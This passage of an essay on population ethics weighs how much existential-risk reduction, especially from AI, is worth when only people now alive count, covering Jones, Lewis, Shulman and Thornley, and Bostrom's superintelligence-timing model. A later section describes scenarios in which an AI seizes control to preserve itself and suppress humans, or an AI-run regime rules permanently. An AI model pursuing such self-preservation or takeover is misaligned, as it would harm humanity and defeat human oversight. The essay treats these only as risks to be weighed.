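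We could instead use Eve's expected welfare, counting nonexistence as zero. But then never creating her counts as a loss to her of all the welfare she would have had, and this brings us close to the total view. Making an exception for cases where she is certain never to exist doesn't help. Suppose we can either give Adam and Eve 10 each, or give Adam 15 and create Eve, also at 15, only if the coin lands on its edge. Eve's expected welfare under the second option is almost zero, so she appears to lose nearly 10 units, more than the 5 that Adam gains. The second option would therefore be wrong, even though it would be permissible to leave Adam at 10 and make sure that Eve never exists.

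A third option is to consider only how well off Eve would be if she existed. This implies that we should create her for certain at −10 rather than take a tiny risk of creating her at −11, when taking the risk is clearly better.

Thomas himself proposes that creating additional people is permissible but not required if their lives would be good in expectation, and wrong if their lives would be bad in expectation. To build a full theory, he starts with principles about when two risky choices are alike. For example, it shouldn't matter which people face which prospects, or whether a given set of results comes up on heads or tails. He proves that, given these principles, what a theory implies about choices without risk determines what it implies about risky ones.

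For a view that is both wide and hard, he compares two options by adding up three things:

- the effect on people who exist either way
- the difference in welfare between the other people in the smaller population and an equal number in the larger one, whoever they are
- the welfare of the surplus people in the larger population, but only if it is negative

Under uncertainty, expected numbers of people and expected welfare take the place of actual ones.

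Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a trillion people will live later, each with a welfare of 60. Otherwise humanity dies out through childlessness, which leaves the living no better or worse off. A project would raise the chance of survival to 81 percent but lower the welfare of each of the 8 billion living people by one unit. On the total view, the living lose 8 billion units, and the expected gain from later people is 600 billion. On Thomas's wide, hard view, the 10 billion expected extra people are all surplus, so their happiness counts for nothing and the loss to the living makes the project wrong. On a soft view, the project might be permissible, but nobody would have to support it.

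Suppose another project, at the same cost, leaves the chance at 80 percent but raises later people's welfare from 60 to 61. The expected gain is 800 billion units, all of which count even if the project also changes who those people are. On Thomas's wide, hard view, the present generation must pay for this project. He concludes that, on many versions of the asymmetry, we would have to make sacrifices to improve future lives, above all by making bad lives fewer and less bad, but would have no comparable reason to ensure that there are any future lives.

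## What preventing extinction is worth if only people now alive count

Existential risk may matter a lot even to someone who sees no reason to ensure that there are future lives, because the existing-people-only view still counts everything that people now alive would lose in SUDDEN DEATH. How much we should pay to avoid that loss depends on how likely it is and how far spending can reduce the risk.

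Lewis (2018) made an early estimate of this value in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. The world then had 7.6 billion people, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone had died then, they would have lost about 32.5 years each, a total of 247 billion life-years. Lewis assumed that the risk of extinction over the century was 1 percent, spread evenly across the years, and that spending $1 billion a year would cut it to 0.99 percent.

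On these round numbers, a year's spending saves about 250,000 life-years in expectation, at roughly $4,000 each. Lewis used ranges for his inputs, and his model gave an average cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a spread from $1,500 to $26,000. (It also gave 330,000 expected life-years per billion dollars, which is only $3,000 each. He probably averaged the cost over many runs, so that a few runs in which the money achieved little pulled the average up.)

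Lewis called this a good buy, since rich countries pay more than that for extra years of life at the margin of their health spending. He didn't think it was the best buy, because the best global health charities are much cheaper. He added that we should be suspicious of any claim that it is the best, because it would be a convenient coincidence if the cause that total utilitarians favour for the sake of trillions of future people were also best for people alive today.

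His figure applies only to money spent straight away. If only people now alive count, the same project will be worth less in ten years, because some of them will have died and the people born since then still won't count. The view therefore favours work on dangers that are close.

### A price for safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that US agencies put on a statistical life, about $10 million. Economists derive such figures from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person. Jones also points out that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19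 pandemic, when the mortality risk was around 0.3 percent.

In his model, a person who cares only about her own life divides her income between consumption and safety. AI may kill everyone at the end of a period of about ten years, and spending on safety lowers that probability. If s is the share of income that she should spend on safety, then

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is the worth of her remaining years ($10 million) divided by her annual consumption ($56,000), which is about 180. For a rough lower bound, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, so she should spend about 1.8 percent of her income on safety.

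His full calculation has three main assumptions:

- Without any spending on safety, the risk is 1 percent.
- No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the total risk to 0.75 percent.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. This is so much more than 1.8 percent mainly because these assumptions imply an effectiveness of 0.275 instead of 0.01. Jones also changes the assumptions one at a time:

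| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| none | 15.8 percent |
| the initial risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent |
| the initial risk is 2 percent | 23.2 percent |
| money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 percent |
| a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 percent |
| a life is worth $5 million | 8.3 percent |
| one future generation also counts | 29.5 percent |

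Because the true values are unknown, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the runs, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. In his baseline, removing all the removable risk would be worth 60 percent of a year's GDP. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending were a fifth as effective, even the first dollar would do more good if consumed.

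Jones has since published the paper as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and its main conclusion is still that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he put that minimum at over $310 billion a year for the United States. In slides from August 2025, he argued for a smaller sum, $100 billion. By comparison, DT Next's *Future-proofing*, an article syndicated from the *New York Times* in 2025, cites an estimate that the world spent little more than $100 million in the previous year on reducing existential risk from AI.

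### Ten years of spending against one year of consumption

These shares of GDP are too high by Jones's own standard. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and lower her risk of death by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The shares are too high because the formula compares ten years of spending with a value of life expressed as a multiple of one year's consumption.

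We can correct this by dividing the value of life by ten. In the formula, that has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so each result for a ten-year period applies to a risk ten times larger. Optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP for a risk of 10 percent and 8.3 percent for a risk of 5 percent. At the 1 percent baseline it is zero, and on the other baseline assumptions spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent.

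This matters less for anyone who thinks the risk is well above 1 percent. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At those levels his case for very large spending survives, provided that money works as well as he assumes. (He also takes it for granted that people will build advanced AI, and so sets aside whether its benefits to them would justify the risk.)

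It is hard to say whether money works that well, and nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety spending reduces the risk. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, doubts that safety spending can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development.

Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, raises the same point, noting that Jones must treat the loss from extinction as the sum of the losses from individual deaths. That may well misdescribe what most people value. But if only people now alive count, the loss from extinction is exactly the sum of their losses, so the objection doesn't affect the answer.

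Chevalier also draws evidence from government spending. The United States has spent roughly $3 billion on defence against asteroids. By her rough estimate, this lowered the chance of one wiping out the American population over ten years by about 12 in a million. That implies a value of only $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's calculation. She suggests the figure may be low because the public misjudges very small risks and because each country hopes others will pay for protection that benefits everyone.

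Spending may also be low because the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, as Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom*. The greater the danger, the less likely people are to be around to enjoy the future, and the less they gain by investing in it, including in safety. Low spending therefore isn't good evidence that people place a low value on their own survival.

### What governments could justify

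Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to any event that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next century of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war, which combine to about 17 percent. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

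They propose a package that includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and work on AI safety. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a cautious $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years. About 80 percent of that benefit, $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if nobody else counts.

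The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours, and they find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This is a judgement they have no data to test. But the estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. For living Americans the package breaks even at just under 0.08 points, and the calculation leaves out smaller disasters that the same measures would prevent. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which makes the benefits more than five times the costs.

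The argument supports much less than concern for all future people would. It gives little reason to build refuges where a few survivors could wait out a catastrophe and then rebuild civilisation, since refuges would save hardly anyone now alive. It also rules out measures that cost living people more than they gain, such as paying researchers large salaries to abandon technologies that pose only a very small risk.

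Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments *should* stop there, because most citizens would reject heavy sacrifices for people who may never exist. They also argue that stopping there would leave existential risk only slightly higher than if governments did more, since the most effective measures already pass the test and measures often overlap. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10 percent chance that it then destroys civilisation. The combined risk is 1 percent. Halving either chance lowers it to 0.5 percent, but halving the other as well lowers it only to 0.25 percent.

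We can test this with Jones's formula, corrected as above, for an initial risk of 10 percent. If only living people count, society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP, which lowers the risk to 6.7 percent. Society might also count 125 later people for each living person, as in SURVIVAL, and give each of them twice the value of an average remaining life, as Jones does for his one future generation. It should then spend about 70 percent of GDP, which lowers the risk to 5.0 percent.

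The first 16 percent of GDP therefore reduces the risk of extinction twice as much as the next 54 percent. Shulman and Thornley may be right that the remaining difference in risk is small, but it still matters on the total view. If a trillion people could come later, removing the last 1.6 percentage points of risk is worth 16 billion expected lives, twice as many as are alive today.

### Bednets, chickens and AI safety

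A programme can be worth its cost to the United States government and still be a poor choice for a donor who wants to save as many living people as possible. The government will pay up to about $10 million to save an American life, while Greaves and MacAskill's estimate implies that bednets against malaria save a life for $4,000.

In an online discussion of Lewis's article, one reader offered a far more optimistic estimate than his. It assumed a 1 in 10 chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and that an extra $1 billion of safety research would cut this risk by a hundredth of itself. That would save 8 million lives in expectation, at $125 each. The table converts the main estimates to a common measure, counting lives anywhere in the world:

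| Estimate | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| AI safety research, optimistic reader | $125 |
| Bednets, Greaves and MacAskill | $4,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, risk falls by 0.5 points | $16,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, risk falls by 0.1 points | $80,000 |
| Lewis, average result | $300,000 |

The most and least favourable estimates of risk reduction differ by a factor of about 2,400, although both count only people now alive. This is mostly because the optimistic reader thinks the risk is ten times as high as Lewis does, and that a single payment of $1 billion achieves what Lewis expects from $1 billion every year for a century. AI safety is over thirty times as good as bednets on the reader's assumptions, while on Lewis's, bednets are at least thirty times as good as reducing extinction risk, even with the round numbers he started with.

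Other considerations shift the comparison by less. Bednets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average victim of a global catastrophe, so comparing by life-years favours bednets more strongly. But work on engineered pandemics could also prevent outbreaks that kill 100 million people. Another participant in the discussion thought such benefits might raise the value of reducing extinction risk tenfold.

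Spending on animals is harder to compare. A critic of Lewis's estimate cited a figure from Animal Charity Evaluators suggesting that about $9,600 could spare more than 100,000 animals from factory farming, or less than ten cents per animal. Anyone who gives a chicken's suffering even a small fraction of the weight of a human's could consider that a much better use of money than the single human life-year in Lewis's estimate.

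But this work is hard to justify on a view that counts only those now alive. Chickens raised for meat live for only weeks, so almost any reform helps birds that haven't hatched yet. If a campaign reduces the number of chickens farmers breed, the birds it spares never exist. A person who holds the existing-people-only view and extends it to animals should therefore give nearly all of this work no weight. To avoid that result, she has to count future suffering, as people who accept the procreation asymmetry do, and then future human misery counts too.

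The same critic argued, much as Knutsson does, that animal suffering could change the conclusion about extinction. Lewis replied that he only meant to show that preventing extinction still has some value on a popular view of population. His estimate does show this if we leave animals out.

### When nobody dies early

None of these calculations gives a reason to prevent LAST GENERATION. Lewis multiplies a probability by the life-years that people would lose, and people who live out full lives lose none. In Jones's model, extinction is bad because it takes away the rest of a living person's life, but the infertility pill doesn't shorten her life. Shulman and Thornley count deaths in a catastrophe, and nobody in LAST GENERATION dies in one.

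The same method would even favour the pill. If we price the 20 units that each person loses in SUDDEN DEATH at $10 million, the one extra unit the pill provides is worth about $500,000 to each person who takes it. A government that counted only its living citizens would have a reason to subsidise the pill and no reason to spend money ensuring that anyone came after them.

Future people can still enter the analysis through the wishes of the living. Shulman and Thornley would include citizens' "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount they would pay to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, this would justify $1.65 billion of annual spending, enough to fund extensive refuges. People who dreaded a childless ending could also pay to prevent one. In LAST GENERATION, though, the living are better off overall,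 even counting any such dread.

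## When the same premise favours taking the risk: the timing of superintelligence

A superintelligent AI might cure ageing, but the case for spending heavily on AI safety considers only the possibility that AI will shorten people's lives. With a cure, people now alive could gain centuries of life, far more than the decades they would lose through extinction. A view on which only these people matter can therefore favour accepting a large risk of extinction.

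Bostrom made this point in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He wrote that if nobody alive today will live long enough to enjoy the resources of space, extinction would deprive each person of about 40 years of life. He considered that a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease, but not one that would outweigh everything else. He also thought it would be rash to rule out that some people alive today will live long enough. For their sake, speed matters as well as safety, because they will benefit only if they are still alive when those resources become available.

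### A patient with heart disease

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how much risk people now alive should accept. He compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient faces a small risk of death each day, and the risk adds up. She might die on the operating table, but if the operation succeeds she gains many healthy years. He thinks humanity is in a similar position, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die fairly soon if nothing changes.

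In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives them another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of that happening, an immediate launch raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

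which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. More generally, if m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after, launching is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The table gives the highest acceptable risk for two estimates of how long people would live after a successful launch:

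| Remaining life after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1 percent | 98.6 percent | 99.7 percent |
| 60 years | 33.3 percent | 66.7 percent | 93.3 percent |

Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, a one-in-three chance of extinction would break even.

These figures assume that everyone gets the treatment. If only a tenth of people did, and the rest lived out their 40 years, the average would be 176 years. The break-even risk would then be about 77 percent, even though nine people in ten would bear that risk without living any longer.

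### How long to wait

People can also postpone the launch while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year before the launch, which corresponds to 40 remaining years, and that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed fraction every year. If p₀ is the risk today and r is the continuous rate at which it falls, the delay that maximises life expectancy is

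t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Waiting pays as long as another year lowers the risk by more than the share of people who die that year and would have survived a launch. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes about 2 percentage points of risk. It also costs the lives of 2.5 percent of people, four fifths of whom would have survived an immediate launch, which is 2 points as well. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, so the best delay is only eight months.

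| Yearly fall in risk | 5 percent risk today | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent | 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1 percent | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10 percent | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
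| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4, but his formula gives 31.4.) The delays are longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly. Very fast research soon finishes most of its work, and there is little point in waiting for research that achieves almost nothing.

The short delays depend heavily on Bostrom's assumed death rate, which is too high for the near future. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.8 percent of the population each year, which is less than a third of the rate he assumes. His constant rate gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that far too many people die early and too many live past 100. With the actual death rate, a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting roughly eight to eleven years instead of eight months, depending on how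 fast the death rate rises as people now alive age. The 97 percent figure doesn't change, because it depends only on average lifespans.

### Distant years and better years

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. The next table adds his changes one after another, for a risk that falls by 10 percent a year:

| Assumptions | 20 percent risk today | 50 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
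| people discount future years at 3 percent | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| life after success is also twice as good | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| extra years also have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting matters more than the table shows. A 3 percent discount rate makes distant centuries nearly worthless today, and it lowers the break-even risk for launching now rather than never from 97 percent to about 44 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore holds only if people care as much about a year in the thirty-first century as about next year.

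The better life would be after a successful launch, the stronger the case for launching early, but only up to a point. However good that life would be, people should wait if waiting makes them more likely to reach it. With a 3 percent discount rate and risk falling by a tenth each year, no improvement in quality of life could justify launching immediately when the risk is above about 34 percent.

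Bostrom gives extra years of life diminishing value to reflect people's caution. As he says, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. But the curve he takes from health economics reflects only mild caution. By that curve, leaving discounting aside, someone with 40 years left would accept a coin flip between immediate death and anything over about 102 years. Many people would surely refuse that too. Even with all his adjustments, if the risk is 50 percent today, people should launch superintelligence after 8.4 years, when there is still a 21 percent chance that everyone dies.

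In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises, Jones also found that the best choice depends on caution. In his model, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly risk of causing extinction. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, the yearly risk is 1 percent, and a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, the planner should run the AI for 40 years, by which time people consume about 55 times as much and the total chance of extinction is a third. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent.

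Jones also finds that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates. This makes sense because a rich person gains little from more consumption but may still want to live another forty years.

### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, then 25 percent for the next year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk today is 50 percent, the best choice in this scenario is to pause for 1.3 years after the system is ready.

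If people could also build the system sooner, Bostrom's advice is to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Skipping the five years means losing the safety research done in them, which on his figures raises the chance of extinction at launch from about 20 to 26 percent. People alive today would still benefit on balance, because at his high death rate about 12 percent of them would have died during those five years. But if a trillion people could come later, the extra six percentage points of risk would mean an expected loss of about 60 billion future lives.

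The advice also depends on someone being able to pause. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead over its competitors, but he says that any such lead is currently a matter of months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore need an agreement or a government order. He lists many ways those could go wrong, including development moving to the military or to less careful countries, the pause becoming permanent, and enforcement requiring a dangerously powerful state. The first half of his advice is much easier to follow than the second, and a developer who followed only the first half would launch at the full 50 percent risk.

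Other changes around that time could change the best length of the pause. If AI made the world more dangerous before the launch, more people would die during the wait. But if medicine lowered the death rate to 1 in 1,400 without superintelligence, the best pause would be much longer. For a system that exists today and carries a 50 percent risk, it would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years with a lower discount rate. Several readers complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

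### The old and the young

Using an average of 40 remaining years obscures a conflict of interest between people with few years left and people with many. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom's formula then implies that someone with 8 years left should want superintelligence launched immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. People who are ill or poor also have less to lose than people who are healthy and comfortable.

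Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off therefore favours an earlier launch. He notes that people in poor countries, though younger, have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. This argument assumes that the poor would receive the treatment, which is far from certain.

Someone might reply that dying before seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. This would favour waiting, since the young have not yet had their seventy years. Bostrom suspects that people find this view plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

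### What living people want

Bostrom sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as digital minds with moral status, aliens and the possibility that people live in a simulation, and he leaves future generations to a separate analysis. He writes that his results don't on their own support any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he wouldn't defend the existing-people-only view as correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, and that it helps to work out each part's implications separately.

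Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in that discussion that the model leaves out much of what living people care about, such as their children having happy lives, the world not ending, and perhaps living in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that people have reason to delay for their grandchildren's sake and to hurry for their parents', and in the paper he judges that these roughly cancel out. He added that AI might help people understand the world, which already baffles most of them. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in the separate analysis of existential risk.

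That last reply is too hasty, because a woman who wants humanity to outlive her has that wish now. If satisfying people's preferences makes their lives go better, a calculation about existing people should include her wish, as Shulman and Thornley recognise.

Another commenter argued that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to live happily. Bostrom answered that governments still behave more as if they cared only about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. He may be right, but people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still care whether there are any.

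The same commenter pointed out that earlier generations could have reasoned the same way. Suppose that in 1700 an alchemist had offered humanity a 5 percent chance of living another 1,400 years and a 95 percent chance of immediate extinction. Accepting would have given each person an expected 70 more years of life, more than most people had left. If only their interests counted, they should have accepted, and almost certainly nobody would be alive today.

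The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Unlike a heart patient deciding about her own operation, a developer who launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström thinks requiring unanimous agreement would go too far, but he thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects most people to reject even a 1 percent chance of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. If so, Bostrom's model doesn't describe what they want, and acting on it would be an extreme form of paternalism.

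Bostrom had told Kulveit that an analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it. This is a fair answer about the paper's purpose, but it doesn't justify acting on the results without asking anyone else. Häggström also dismisses Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring one perspective as "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, when an analysis that includes future people may come too late. Bostrom has said he might never write that second analysis.

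According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), the accelerationist who calls himself Beff Jezos praised the paper and Torres called it abhorrent. Torres's equivalence view also gives no weight to unlived lives, but it doesn't require adding up everyone's expected years of life and taking risks with the total.

### Killing 97 percent of people

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A reader objected that the model therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of a random 97 percent of people, if survivors in each case live another 1,400 years, because the average number of years is the same. But hardly anyone would approve of killing 7.76 billion people to give 240 million others very long lives.

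The reader added that the gamble should seem even worse to anyone who cares at all about later generations. If 3 percent of people survive for certain, they can have descendants, but the gamble will probably leave nobody alive. This is close to Parfit's point about the last 1 percent, applied to risk.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that this doesn't make the risk acceptable. He also thinks killing people may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. The killings would also leave some people with 1,400 years and others with none, which matters to anyone who objects to unequal outcomes.

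The more careful models have the same feature at lower levels of risk. If the risk is 50 percent today and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the timing model is when the risk is still 32 percent. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress is serious, but a strict utilitarian can't use it, and it isn't obvious that someone who knowingly launches a system with a 32 percent chance of killing everyone is merely allowing something to happen.

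### Giving later people some weight

Bostrom's results change quickly if people are willing to give up anything for later generations. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the timing model assuming people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. People now alive can then expect 1,008 more years instead of 1,120, and the chance of extinction at launch falls from about 19 to 6 percent. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the optimal delay is at least 28 years in every case the reader examined.

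We can also add later people to the model directly. Suppose that each of them would live for 80 years, and that none of them will exist if the launch goes wrong. The table uses the same initial risk and rate of safety progress:

| Weight of a later person's year | Later people per living person | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | any number | 8 months | 19 percent |
| one tenth | 125 | 5.5 years | 11 percent |
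| full | 125 | 24 years | 1.6 percent |
| full | 12,500 | 80 years | 0.004 percent |

There are 125 later people per living person in SURVIVAL and 12,500 in Newberry's Earth-only estimate. With Newberry's figure, a 24-year delay is justified even if each later person gets only a hundredth of the weight of a living person. So someone who thinks the reason to create a happy person is very weak should still reject most of the early launches in Bostrom's tables, if these reasons add up across people.

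The longest delays follow from assuming that safety research never slows down and that nothing else ends humanity in the meantime. If other dangers carried a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove them, even someone who cared only about whether humanity survives should launch it after about 29 years. After that, another year of waiting would add more risk than it removed.

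The two approaches also differ on what would count as success. If superintelligence gave 8 billion people another 1,400 years each and nobody ever had another child, then on the view that only existing people count, nothing would have gone wrong. These would be Parfit's thousand-year people, and he thought it would be very bad if history ended with them.

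## Which existential risks each view puts first

In Parfit's example, people live well for a thousand years, but nobody comes after them. Humanity could also last for ages while most people live badly. Existential risk covers both outcomes, because a permanent tyranny can destroy the chance of a good future as surely as an asteroid can.

Two more invented outcomes help distinguish these dangers. In each, people now alive do as well as in SURVIVAL, and a trillion later people live under a system that nobody can change. The later people have dull lives, at 5, in GREY LOCK-IN and miserable lives, at −20, in CRUEL LOCK-IN.

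| Outcome | Later people | Total | Average | Sum with a critical level of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURVIVAL | 60 | 60.4 trillion | 59.9 | 40.24 trillion |
| GREY LOCK-IN | 5 | 5.4 trillion | 5.4 | −14.76 trillion |
| CRUEL LOCK-IN | −20 | −19.6 trillion | −19.4 | −39.76 trillion |
| SUDDEN DEATH | never exist | 0.24 trillion | 30 | 0.08 trillion |

On the total view, GREY LOCK-IN loses 55 trillion units compared with SURVIVAL, almost as much as SUDDEN DEATH, and CRUEL LOCK-IN loses 80 trillion. The average view and a critical level of 20 both rank GREY LOCK-IN below SUDDEN DEATH, even though people in GREY LOCK-IN have lives worth living. On the existing-people-only view, neither lock-in matters, because nobody now alive is worse off.

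### If people will exist anyway

Someone who sees no value in creating happy people can still care how people fare once they exist. Greaves and MacAskill use this point to defend strong longtermism to readers who reject the total view. They accept that on a person-affecting view, premature extinction is in itself at worst neutral. But they think superintelligent AI could lead to a huge population whatever we do now, and our present choices would then affect how well those people live.

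They describe two ways this could go wrong. An AI might seize control to protect itself and gather resources for its aims, then eliminate or permanently suppress humans. Or an authoritarian country might build superintelligence first and dominate the world, and its leader might hand power to an AI that shares his goals. That AI could copy itself and never die, so its regime might last as long as civilisation. It would want a large workforce and the resources of other stars for many goals, even building the grandest possible temples.

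Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1 percent or more this century, and assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such cases. Even with only 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, every $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives, while $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives. They have no hard data on how much the spending would help. Someone who holds the neutral view also can't count the whole benefit, because some of these catastrophes would leave nobody to live badly. For example, if a superintelligence killed everyone and filled the galaxy with unconscious machines, the result would be equivalent to extinction on the neutral view.

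Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, defended a similar position in an online discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). He sees no benefit in ensuring that future people exist, so he thinks preventing extinction saves only the billions of people it would kill. If humanity survives, though, its descendants could far outnumber those people, and he would prioritize making the descendants' lives go well.

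People who focus on suffering have an even stronger reason to care about bad survival. If we add up welfare under the procreation asymmetry, the later people in CRUEL LOCK-IN contribute 20 trillion units of misery, 125 times what the living lose in SUDDEN DEATH. Writers on the subject call risks of suffering on an astronomical scale "s-risks". Preventing extinction could increase these risks by making a long future more likely. In the *Discussion Thread* that Tremlett (2025) opened alongside the symposium, one participant argued that the far future looks bad on average, so reducing extinction risk just makes more of it likely. Greaves and MacAskill's argument still works for someone this pessimistic, because a bad future is worth improving even if it never becomes better than no future.

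MacAskill takes a milder position. In a footnote to the essay series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), he suggests giving suffering roughly four to ten times as much weight as happiness. He still suspects that making good futures better usually matters more than preventing s-risks, because he expects terrible futures to be hard to prevent and less common than missed opportunities.

At a weight of ten, turning CRUEL LOCK-IN into SURVIVAL gains 260 trillion units, and turning GREY LOCK-IN into SURVIVAL gains 55 trillion. If both were equally easy to prevent, preventing the cruel future would deserve more effort as long as it was at least about a fifth as likely as the grey one, but nobody knows whether it is.

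### Different people and different numbers

MacAskill raised the non-identity problem with St Jules, asking whether anyone can benefit future people when almost anything we do changes which people will exist. St Jules replied that wide person-affecting views avoid this problem by favouring the better-off of two possible people while staying neutral about creating either. Greaves and MacAskill also rely on wide views, and dismiss narrow ones as implausible because they can't compare futures that contain different people. In a handout on neutrality and longtermism, Steele similarly allows that someone can be neutral about adding people and still rank populations of equal size by their total welfare.

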